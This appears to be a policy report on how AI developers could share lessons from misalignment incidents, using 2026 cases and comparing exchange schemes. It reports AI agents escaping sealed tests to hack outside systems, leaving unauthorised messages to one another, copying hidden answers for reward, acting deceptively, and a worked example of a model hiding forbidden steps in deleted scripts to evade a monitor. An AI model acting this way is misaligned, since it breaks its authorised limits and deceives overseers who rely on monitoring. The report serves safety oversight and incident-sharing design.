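| OpenAI connects its own alert to Hugging Face, 20 July | Its own investigation, probably helped by Hugging Face's announcement | No, because Hugging Face did not know whom to warn |
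| Anthropic searches its test runs, 23 July | OpenAI's announcement | Probably, if it had come as quickly |
| Irregular alerts other developers, late July | A private message from Anthropic | Yes, and this is what happened |
| Anthropic finds its January incident, August | Collecting records for METR | No warning was involved |
| Volunteers and Wikimedia find more activity by OpenAI's agents, September and October | News reports | No, because nobody had a full list of the sites to warn |

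Anthropic's search is the clearest example of vicarious learning in this record. To begin the search, Anthropic needed to know only that another developer's model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. It did not need to know that the developer was OpenAI or how the model got out, so an agency could have given the warning in one sentence without those details.

The agency would have had to act quickly, however. California's 15-day limit, counted from 20 July, would have made OpenAI's report due on 4 August, eight days after Anthropic found its own incidents and told Irregular. New York's 72-hour limit, which is not yet in force, would have made it due by 23 July, the day Anthropic began its search. The agency would still have needed time to read the report and write a warning.

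A private warning might also have put less pressure on developers to act. By 23 July, OpenAI's hack was international news, and any developer later found to have ignored a similar problem would have looked careless. The mines in Gowrisankaran and colleagues' study seem to have responded more to that kind of pressure than to new information. Anthropic says it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, but doesn't say whether a private message from an official would have prompted it too.

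Irregular's messages show that a private channel can work. Irregular acted as an intermediary, although nobody had appointed it, and it had an obvious commercial reason to act quickly. Google learned about three break-ins it had missed, told the companies concerned and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. None of this depended on press coverage. But Irregular sent its warnings only after hearing from Anthropic, which had begun looking because of a public announcement. It is also unclear whether Irregular told each developer about other developers' incidents or only about that developer's own, and Irregular had no reason to contact developers that did not use it.

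The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, might have benefited from an earlier warning. From 25 to 28 July it ran hacking tests in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. In 122 attempts it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

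The tests began four days after OpenAI's announcement, so publicity had not been enough to stop them. They also began one day after Anthropic discovered that the same model, Mythos 5, had published malicious software on the real internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic's post says that it told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but does not mention the Institute. A telephone call on 24 July might have led the Institute to postpone its tests or limit the models' access. (The Institute published its own account on 4 August, a week after the tests ended, which was quicker than most of the companies.)

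### What agencies were told

None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer, including the Hugging Face hack, triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the hack, KQED noted. By September, OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to PYMNTS.

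The European Union received at least one formal report, which OpenAI filed about the German wiki. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the filing but would not say when it was made, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's agents were using the wiki in the spring, so the Commission could have had the report before 4 September, while volunteers, Wikimedia and other developers knew nothing of the incident. If the report arrived later, the Commission may have learned of the incident from the news. The Hugging Face hack may not have required a European report, since the model mainly responsible was never on the market.

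No public evidence shows that a report to an agency led another developer to look for a problem in 2026. This could still have happened, since an official's private call would leave no public trace. But Anthropic and Irregular have each explained what prompted them to act, and neither mentioned an agency. The 2026 record therefore suggests that the existing arrangements contributed little, though it is only weak evidence about what a good agency could do.

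### Was it the test or the model?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed at first about how to classify their failures. In July Anthropic wrote that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude could reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had found their own way out of a closed environment.

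This classification affects how other developers respond to the news. If the cause was operational, developer B only needs to check the network settings of its tests and fix any problems. If the cause was misalignment, B also needs to examine how it trains its models, because the same tendency could appear outside test environments.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July judgement and now blamed two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

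Several experiments led to the change. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it could see to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence out of context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

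Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The two incidents therefore have different lessons, although the July post had given both the same main cause.

A third result bears on a reason Google gave for not publishing, that its own model had shown restraint. In July Anthropic had taken some comfort from an internal research model that stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran that incident from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Its original restraint may have been luck, or what Dahlin and colleagues call a spurious success. Without similar reruns, nobody can tell whether Gemini would usually stop. Outside researchers could not have asked for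 such reruns before September because they did not know about the incidents.

Anthropic's first classification lasted 41 days. California does not require a company to correct its report, so an agency could have kept the July version on file indefinitely. A company that believed it had an operational failure might not have filed a report, because the law's deception category concerns how a model behaves. The EU's code of practice is better suited to this problem because it requires updates and a final report.

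The operational explanation was incomplete but not false. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The Next Web went further and described the four cases as a problem in the supply chain for tests "rather than four independent model failures". A shared supplier explains why the incidents happened in so many companies at about the same time, but not why some models stopped and others carried on.

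### Lessons that other developers could use

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, contains the closest real equivalent to the causal account that B needs from A. In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their environment for unintended ways to complete tasks, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent copied an answer it should not have been able to see and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour, and it has not shown that the model would have behaved well with different rewards.

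B could search its own training records for the same pattern. The report contains other findings that B could also check:

- *Impossible tasks:* No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the hack. B could look for unsolvable tasks in its own tests, and reward models for saying that they are stuck.
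- *Unauthorised cooperation:* Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another, and did so more often as training went on. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.
- *Monitoring:* OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.
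- *Missed warnings:* An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the significance of this, and the tests resumed.

The last finding is that a warning took about six weeks to go from one part of OpenAI to another and still did not arrive in a useful form. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff also traced an alert on 27 June to the message board, then decided that the test could continue. The same thing could happen if B received a one-line warning from an agency, because someone at B would have to recognise what the warning meant and have the authority to stop a test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false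 alarm.

Anthropic used some of this information to build a test inspired by parts of the Hugging Face incident. It also built tests based on its own incidents, and ran its models through all of them. In one replication of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation. A count of incidents or a brief warning would not have been enough to build the Hugging Face test, because Anthropic had to know roughly what the agents had done and in what circumstances.

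Anthropic's own account gives B a possible remedy without a full explanation. Adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour on one test, but Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training and could not find a single root cause. It had full access to its own models and was reporting more than a month after the discovery, so a developer required by law to give a definite cause within days would probably have to guess. Anthropic also published the complete record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it.

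### A failed model that nobody outside could study

Misalignment can also appear in ordinary testing, without any break-in. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Other developers know about the problem mainly from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, says that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised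 to do and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

B can learn from this that a newer model may be less honest than the one before, and that OpenAI's tests could detect the difference. To avoid the same result, B would need to know what changed in training between the two models, which it cannot learn from this.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the withheld model's predecessor, in September, it published a safety overview that described the model's protections and compared it with earlier models. Companies normally write such documents for a release, and California's law also ties its transparency reports to new models that developers deploy. Models that pass therefore come with detailed safety accounts, while the only public account of one that fails may be a few remarks to a journalist. This is a simple case of what Denrell calls the undersampling of failure. OpenAI deserves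 credit for withholding the model and saying why, but other developers would have learned nothing if a company had cancelled a model quietly.

Joint research lets developers share what they learn about training without announcing a failure. One example is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread when developers train models with rewards. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Other developers can test that prediction on their own models.

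A paper like this describes a mechanism B can look for, which the Astra interview does not. But it doesn't report that a particular recipe produced a deceptive model in September, and researchers choose which findings to write up and when. The most useful document for B would link the general mechanism to what went wrong with the shelved model.

### What staff may tell outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can help companies learn from one another's failures because they see confidential material and publish some of what they find. How much they learn depends on the developer's terms. METR, which took no payment, investigated the Hugging Face hack with Redwood Research and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July (METR 2026). The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents from training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed,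 at OpenAI's request, not to study how effective the company's safeguards had been.

These limits excluded much of what B would want to know. OpenAI described the rewarded behaviour and the missed warnings in its own report, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check that account. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

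Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement's value to other developers depends on what METR finds and can publish.

OpenAI's employees have been less certain about what they may say. Fortune (2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI executives had pressured employees to keep quiet about the German wiki. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

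On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

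The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have good reasons to control sensitive information, because leaked details of training methods or security weaknesses could do damage. But whichever side is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious. A researcher who is unsure what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator less, and is most likely to leave out details about training that outsiders cannot find without help. Written permission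 like that in Anthropic's agreement would reduce this uncertainty if it covered informal conversations as well as scheduled interviews.

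## Ways to share an incident without naming the developer

Developer B needs some details that could identify developer A, though it does not need to know that the incident happened there. The format an intermediary chooses determines which of those details reach B.

Suppose developer A gives an intermediary this full account. Developer A trained a model on long programming tasks, rewarding it for finishing and subtracting points whenever a monitor raised an alarm. The monitor read every command the model typed, but not the contents of the scripts it wrote. The model learned to put forbidden steps, such as switching off a failing check, into a short script, run it and then delete it. It did this in about 3% of sessions. The monitor missed the behaviour for nine days, until an engineer investigating an unrelated fault noticed files appearing and vanishing within a minute. The developer stopped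 subtracting points for alarms, made the monitor read scripts and retrained the model. The rate fell to about 0.1% of sessions.

### What B could do with each format

An agency that publishes *annual totals*, as California's law requires, might report three incidents of "deception of monitoring". B's safety team could use that figure to argue for a larger budget, but they still wouldn't know where to look.

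*Coded records* sort each incident into fixed categories. Developer A's record might list the behaviour as concealment from a monitor, the setting as programming, the main cause as reward design, the discovery as accidental and the harm as none. Developer B could then review its own rewards, but it may have dozens, most of them harmless.

Codes are more useful when they cover many incidents. If developers had found seven out of ten concealment incidents by chance, B would have good reason to doubt its own monitoring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a small public example, lists 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each one for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. Twenty-five involved some overreach and some deception. The scores show how often the two occur together, but not what kind of training led to either.

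A *de-identified causal account* would include nearly all of A's story but omit the company's name, the dates, the product and the size of the model. It is the only format from which B would learn why the failure happened. B could then check whether any of its own rewards subtract points for alarms and whether its monitor reads scripts, and copy the remedy.

A also has more reason to object to this format than to the others, because it could reveal trade secrets. But B only needs to know that A's training lowered the reward when the monitor raised an alarm, not the exact number of points, the tasks or the code. Lowering the reward in this way is a fairly ordinary idea that rivals may already use. A's objection would be stronger if the failure came from an unusual method that made its models better than B's. An intermediary might then have to describe the mistake in general terms, and B would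 learn less.

An *urgent warning* gives developers something to search for, such as "scripts that a model writes, runs and deletes in the same session". B could search its logs the afternoon it received the warning. Anthropic started its search in July 2026 with about as little information. But B might find no such scripts and stop worrying, even though its model hides forbidden steps in some other way.

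A warning could also help somebody who wants to get an AI agent past a monitor, because it points to a likely blind spot. Security researchers have the same problem with software flaws, and commonly tell the software's maker privately before they publish. An intermediary could likewise warn developers first, and the public after developers have had time to fix their monitors.

A *shared test* reproduces the failure. The intermediary would build a mock programming project with a tedious check that keeps failing and a monitor that ignores scripts, then count how often a model hides a step. The test would show B how often its own model does this, however that model was trained, and would reveal very little about how A trains its models.

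B would need to run the test many times. If its model hid steps 3% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) that 100 runs would all miss the behaviour. If the rate were one in 1,000, B would need about 3,000 runs to have the same chance of catching it. A good result would still not prove much about other blind spots. The model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, or B might train the model on the test until it passed.

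| Format | What B could do | What it leaves out | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual total | Justify looking for deception | Everything about the cause | Very little, unless the count is tiny |
| Coded record | Compare its own record with others', review its rewards | How the causes combined | A's identity, if the categories are narrow |
| De-identified causal account | Look for the same cause and copy the remedy | Dates, product, model size | A's identity and part of its training method |
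| Urgent warning | Search its logs the same day | Why the model did it | A weakness that others may not have fixed |
| Shared test | Measure its own model | A's training | A working example of how to evade a monitor |

An intermediary could send a warning within days, an account of the same incident once A has found the cause, and a test once somebody has built one. B could also use the test to check whether copying A's remedy had worked.

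### How few details identify a developer

Suppose five developers could have had the incident. Each detail that fits only half of them halves the number of candidates, so two such details leave about one (5 ÷ 4 = 1.25). Developer B can rule itself out, so it starts with four candidates, and two details leave exactly one. By comparison, picking out one of the 4,695 reports that NASA's ASRS received from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026 would take about 12 such details.

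A's account contains more than two such details. Perhaps only three of the five companies train models on programming tasks that long, and only one of those is known to use a monitor that reads commands. Rivals can also draw on research papers, release dates, job advertisements and former colleagues. If A had just delayed a model without explanation, they might guess correctly even without technical details. Journalists could also ask all five companies about the incident. If the other four denied having had it, A's refusal to comment would identify A.

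The intermediary should remove the date and the model's size, which help to identify A and are of little use to B. The reward scheme is essential to B, and it identifies A only if few other developers use a similar one. The intermediary could count how many developers fit each combination of details and publish only combinations that fit at least three. But it would have to know how all five developers train their models, which they may be unwilling to tell it.

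The government could instead wait until more developers had adopted the method, or merge several similar incidents into one account. Waiting would leave B exposed in the meantime, and merging works only if similar incidents have happened. The government could also collect reports from the many companies that adapt or use AI models, as well as from those that train the largest ones. That would make A harder to identify, although readers would still know that an account of training a very large model came from one of the five.

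METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how anonymity works in practice with so few companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. The companies could redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves before it went into the public report, and METR concedes that this removed some interesting supporting details. Because METR named the four participants, readers know that any statement about an unnamed participant is about one of those four.

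Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. None of the four did, but if a fifth company had joined and withdrawn because its results were bad, readers would not know, and they would see too few failures, which is the undersampling problem Denrell describes.

A small group of developers could instead name the developer in reports shared only within the group, as the nuclear industry's INPO does. The developer that had the incident would then have to trust the others not to leak the account or use it to win customers.

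### Adding random noise to counts

Even an annual total can reveal what other developers reported if the total is small. If B had reported two of the year's three incidents, it would know that its rivals together had reported one.

An agency could prevent this by publishing a slightly wrong number on purpose. *Differential privacy*, a mathematical standard that the US Census Bureau used for its 2020 census, gives a rule for how wrong the number has to be:

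**published count = true count + random noise of scale s/ε**

Here *s* is the most that the hidden information could change the count. The setting ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection. Adding or removing the hidden information can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so the published figure can make a reader only somewhat more confident that a particular incident took place.

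The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √2 × s/ε. A single incident can change the count by one, so *s* is 1, and at ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4. An error of that size would not matter for the ASRS, which receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but it is nearly half of a true count of three. The published figure, rounded to a whole number, would be wrong by two or more about 22% of the time. If the true count rose from three to five the following year, the increase would only equal the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two published figures.

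This setting hides whether any one incident happened, but it does not hide A if all three incidents were A's. To protect a whole developer, the agency must set *s* to the largest number of incidents that any developer could have. If that number is five, the standard deviation at ε = 1 is about 7.1, more than twice the count. The agency could reduce the noise by choosing a larger ε, but at ε = 3 a single incident could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 20, which is weak protection.

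Splitting the total by training method would distort the figures more, because each smaller count would need its own noise. Noise also cannot protect an explanation of what caused an incident, because randomly changing details in a description of a reward scheme would make it useless. With five developers, an agency would do better to publish a range such as "one to five incidents", which is vague but not misleading.

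### Who could run the exchange

Where a government agency already receives the reports, it is the obvious candidate to share them without naming the developer. It can require a developer to answer questions, and it could warn every developer, including those outside any industry group. But the reporting developer would be giving its account to the state that might fine it. Wei and Heim suggest using separate systems to avoid this conflict.

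The United States has planned something closer to an exchange, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI like those in other industries. The White House ordered it in 2025. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described its progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The center's subject is AI security, so it might not accept an incident like A's, which involved no attack.

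A neutral public body would play the role that NASA plays in aviation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that an independent outside organisation collect compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Such a body would have no customers and would not impose fines. It would need staff who understand how developers train models, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire from the same small group of people.

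An industry group can start without a new law, and its members already have the expertise. But the companies whose failures it studies might also decide what it publishes and who can join.

Of these options, only a shared testing firm can examine several developers' models directly. It could turn A's incident into a test, run the test on B's model and tell B privately how often the model hid its steps. B would get a useful result without reading anything about A. Irregular's notices to its clients in July 2026 show that a firm in this position can act quickly if it chooses to.

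But the firm needs the developers' cooperation, and they can take their business or their models elsewhere. METR says its own need for good working relationships affected the design of its exercise and which redactions it was willing to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

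### The SAFE draft

The most detailed plan for an AI exchange came out of the Hugging Face hack. In late July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI tools for computer security. On 4 August, participants published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft and took NASA's system for pilots as an example.

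SAFE would collect confidential reports, notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. No single company would control its findings. The Linux Foundation adds that SAFE could publish reusable tests and detection rules, which correspond to the shared test and the urgent warning above.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. The draft sets these deadlines:

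| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible; 72 hours for customers whose data a credible exposure affects |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, when appropriate |
| Report on remedies | 90 days |

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack well within four days of connecting it to its own models, so the draft might have made more difference to companies that disclosed incidents later or never disclosed them.

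The draft also deals sensibly with a question that divided OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. It states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a developer must still report if its model believed it was in a simulation. A company could therefore report an incident without first deciding whether it was misalignment or a mistake in setting up a test.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the publication rule's 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A member that thought its incident too minor to disclose, as Google did with Gemini's break-ins, could also argue that publication was not appropriate. If A did follow the rule, it would publish a report on itself within a month, so SAFE offers initial confidentiality more than lasting anonymity.

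A might not have to report its incident at all. Its model entered nobody else's system and exposed no data, so the incident would qualify only if it was one of the near misses that the draft covers. Members must preserve evidence that includes prompts, records of what an agent did, its permissions and its use of tools. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. In A's case, that software would record the model writing and deleting scripts, which would be enough for a warning or a test. It would not record the reward that taught the model to do this, because the model received that reward earlier, in training.

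Liability is a more serious obstacle. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a legal promise that what a company reports will not count against it. NASA destroys a pilot's original report, while SAFE would ask A to keep evidence that somebody suing A might later demand. Discarding that evidence would make the lessons worse, so the problem is hard to solve without a change in the law. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But most of the companies with the most to lose had not joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing from the alliance at its launch (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*).

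In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once filed a report with NASA, raises two other problems. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public institution with no commercial interest in aviation, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina also fears that lessons will stay among members while everyone else repeats the same mistakes. He proposes "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow exceptions that expire. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

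A reader of the article replied that lawmakers would struggle to offer AI companies the kind of immunity pilots get after a summer in which models escaped. That is probably true of general immunity, but a narrower rule might be easier to defend. It would keep SAFE reports out of lawsuits but let people sue over the same events using other evidence.

In September the website of the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed SAFE as a request for comments. No public record shows that the exchange has opened or that it has analysed an incident.

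### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most capable models. The agreement is the only one of these schemes that is already in use and directly connects most of the leading American developers.

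The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), other hostile inputs and the poisoning of training data.
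- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking and "model autonomy".

A could probably fit its incident under the first heading, since the model exploited a flaw in A's monitor. But all the examples there involve an outsider attacking a model, and autonomy is listed only as a capability. The list doesn't clearly cover an explanation of how an ordinary reward made a model deceptive, though it doesn't exclude one either.

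The Forum's paper does recognise the value of near misses, but it argues that minor incidents and early signs of trouble belong in voluntary channels, because a legal duty to report all of them would overwhelm officials with paperwork. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion, since the duty would bind them. But the paper rightly points out that if telling the Forum about an incident could trigger a duty to report it to the government, a developer's lawyers might advise it to tell nobody.

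To address worries about trade secrets, the agreement limits what B may do with A's information. B may use it for purposes such as testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and safety-related training, but not to make a better product. This limit is hard to enforce, because A cannot see B's training runs and would struggle to prove that B had borrowed an idea from an incident report.

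In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum describes its first-year results as "promising" and says that shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies. It mentions collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could help with either legitimate or harmful work in biology and hacking. This is decent evidence that competitors will share useful material, but the Forum gives no number of incidents, and none of its examples is a misalignment incident.

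In the summer of 2026, Anthropic attributed its search to OpenAI's public announcement, even though both companies had been parties to the agreement for 16 months. This is weak evidence against private sharing, because OpenAI went public only a day after it had connected the hack to its models, which left little time for a private channel to do better. No sharing agreement could have passed on the earlier warning signs that OpenAI's own leaders had missed.

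The Forum keeps some material private because people could use it to do harm. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a certain kind of reward teaches models to hide things. Companies outside the Forum receive neither kind of information, and Just Security notes that these include SpaceXAI and all start-ups and smaller companies. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

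### Whether competition law stands in the way

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and people at AI companies worry that working together on safety could attract an investigation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a request from Anthropic for regulators to explain what kinds of coordination they would allow.

The rules have become less clear since the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors near the end of the Biden administration without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies in May to include safe harbours for AI safety and security when they write new guidelines. A company can ask for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security warns that the answer often takes months. B could not wait that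 long for an urgent warning.

The antitrust risk depends a good deal on what the companies share. An account of how a model hid its steps contains no information about prices, customers or release dates. If A and B then promised each other not to use the reward scheme, they would be agreeing to limit how they compete, and a regulator might reasonably take more interest. An intermediary that sends everyone the same de-identified account and lets each developer decide what to do should therefore be safer than private meetings between A and B. The Forum's agreement has also operated for well over a year under legal arrangements that the Forum says comply with antitrust law, so legal uncertainty has not prevented all sharing.

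Lawfare describes several ways to remove the doubt. Congress could create a safe harbour for safety work, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies could also announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition before condemning it.

According to AIP's page on the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), members of both houses of Congress introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 to settle how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The House version that AIP lists has co-sponsors from both parties. The bill's title refers to adversarial threats and security risks, so A would want to know whether the protection extended to a model that misbehaved without any adversary.

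### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It manages the standard public list of software vulnerabilities and a database through which airlines share safety data. In autumn 2024 it launched AI Incident Sharing, in which a group of trusted organisations receives anonymised data about real incidents. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of the group. This gives companies a reason to contribute, since submitting a report may get them access to the group's data.

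The scheme uses coded records in STIX, a standard format that security teams already use to exchange information about attacks (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*). A record can describe the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Software can read these records automatically, which makes it easier to spot a pattern across hundreds of them.

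MITRE invites reports of accidents as well as attacks, so A could submit its incident. But the format comes from computer security and would suit the incident poorly, because A has no attacker to describe and the reward scheme has no obvious place among the details that Colter and colleagues list. The companies that helped build MITRE's scheme were mainly banks, security firms and other users of AI, and Microsoft was the only one that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

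MITRE's plans for 2025 included faster sharing of anonymised information about failures, and vulnerability reports that others could reproduce (MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025). The results so far are mostly in ATLAS, its public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 20 new case studies, more than 45 new techniques and the first of a planned series of rapid reports on emerging incidents. The project also wrote software that lets a company attack its own chatbot with hidden instructions. This is the kind of shared test B would want, though for a different problem. Cunningham and Dotter do not say how many incidents organisations have exchanged privately or whether any recipient acted on one.

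### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an online form that lets a person who finds a problem send one report to many recipients. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. People were asked for only seven pieces of information in one system and 53 in another. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

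Suppose an outside researcher testing A's released model notices the vanishing scripts and fills in the FLARE-AI form. The researcher answers questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which has to go elsewhere for legal reasons. Only six of up to 30 fields are required. FLARE-AI then produces a report that software can read and suggests where to send it. The researcher could send it to A, B, the other developers and a public incident database at the same time.

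B would therefore hear of the problem without A's permission. FLARE-AI also has the widest scope of the four schemes, because it accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, whether or not it concerns security. But an outsider can see what a model does and not how A trained it, so the report could contain enough for a warning or a test, but probably not a causal account. The report would normally have to identify A's model, so it protects the person who reports more than it protects the developer.

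Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI does not store reports on its own servers, and the person reporting decides who receives them. But each recipient still has a copy, so a researcher who sent a new way of evading monitors to twenty organisations would be relying on all twenty to keep it secure.

The evidence for FLARE-AI comes from security researchers who used early versions to report flaws they had already found. Their comments led to clearer wording and other improvements to the form. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more reports or faster repairs.

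| Scheme | Who receives the lessons | Would it cover A's incident? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Members and affected organisations; the public for some findings | Only if it counts as a near miss | None; still a proposal in September 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Probably, as an exploitable flaw | Improvements described in general terms |
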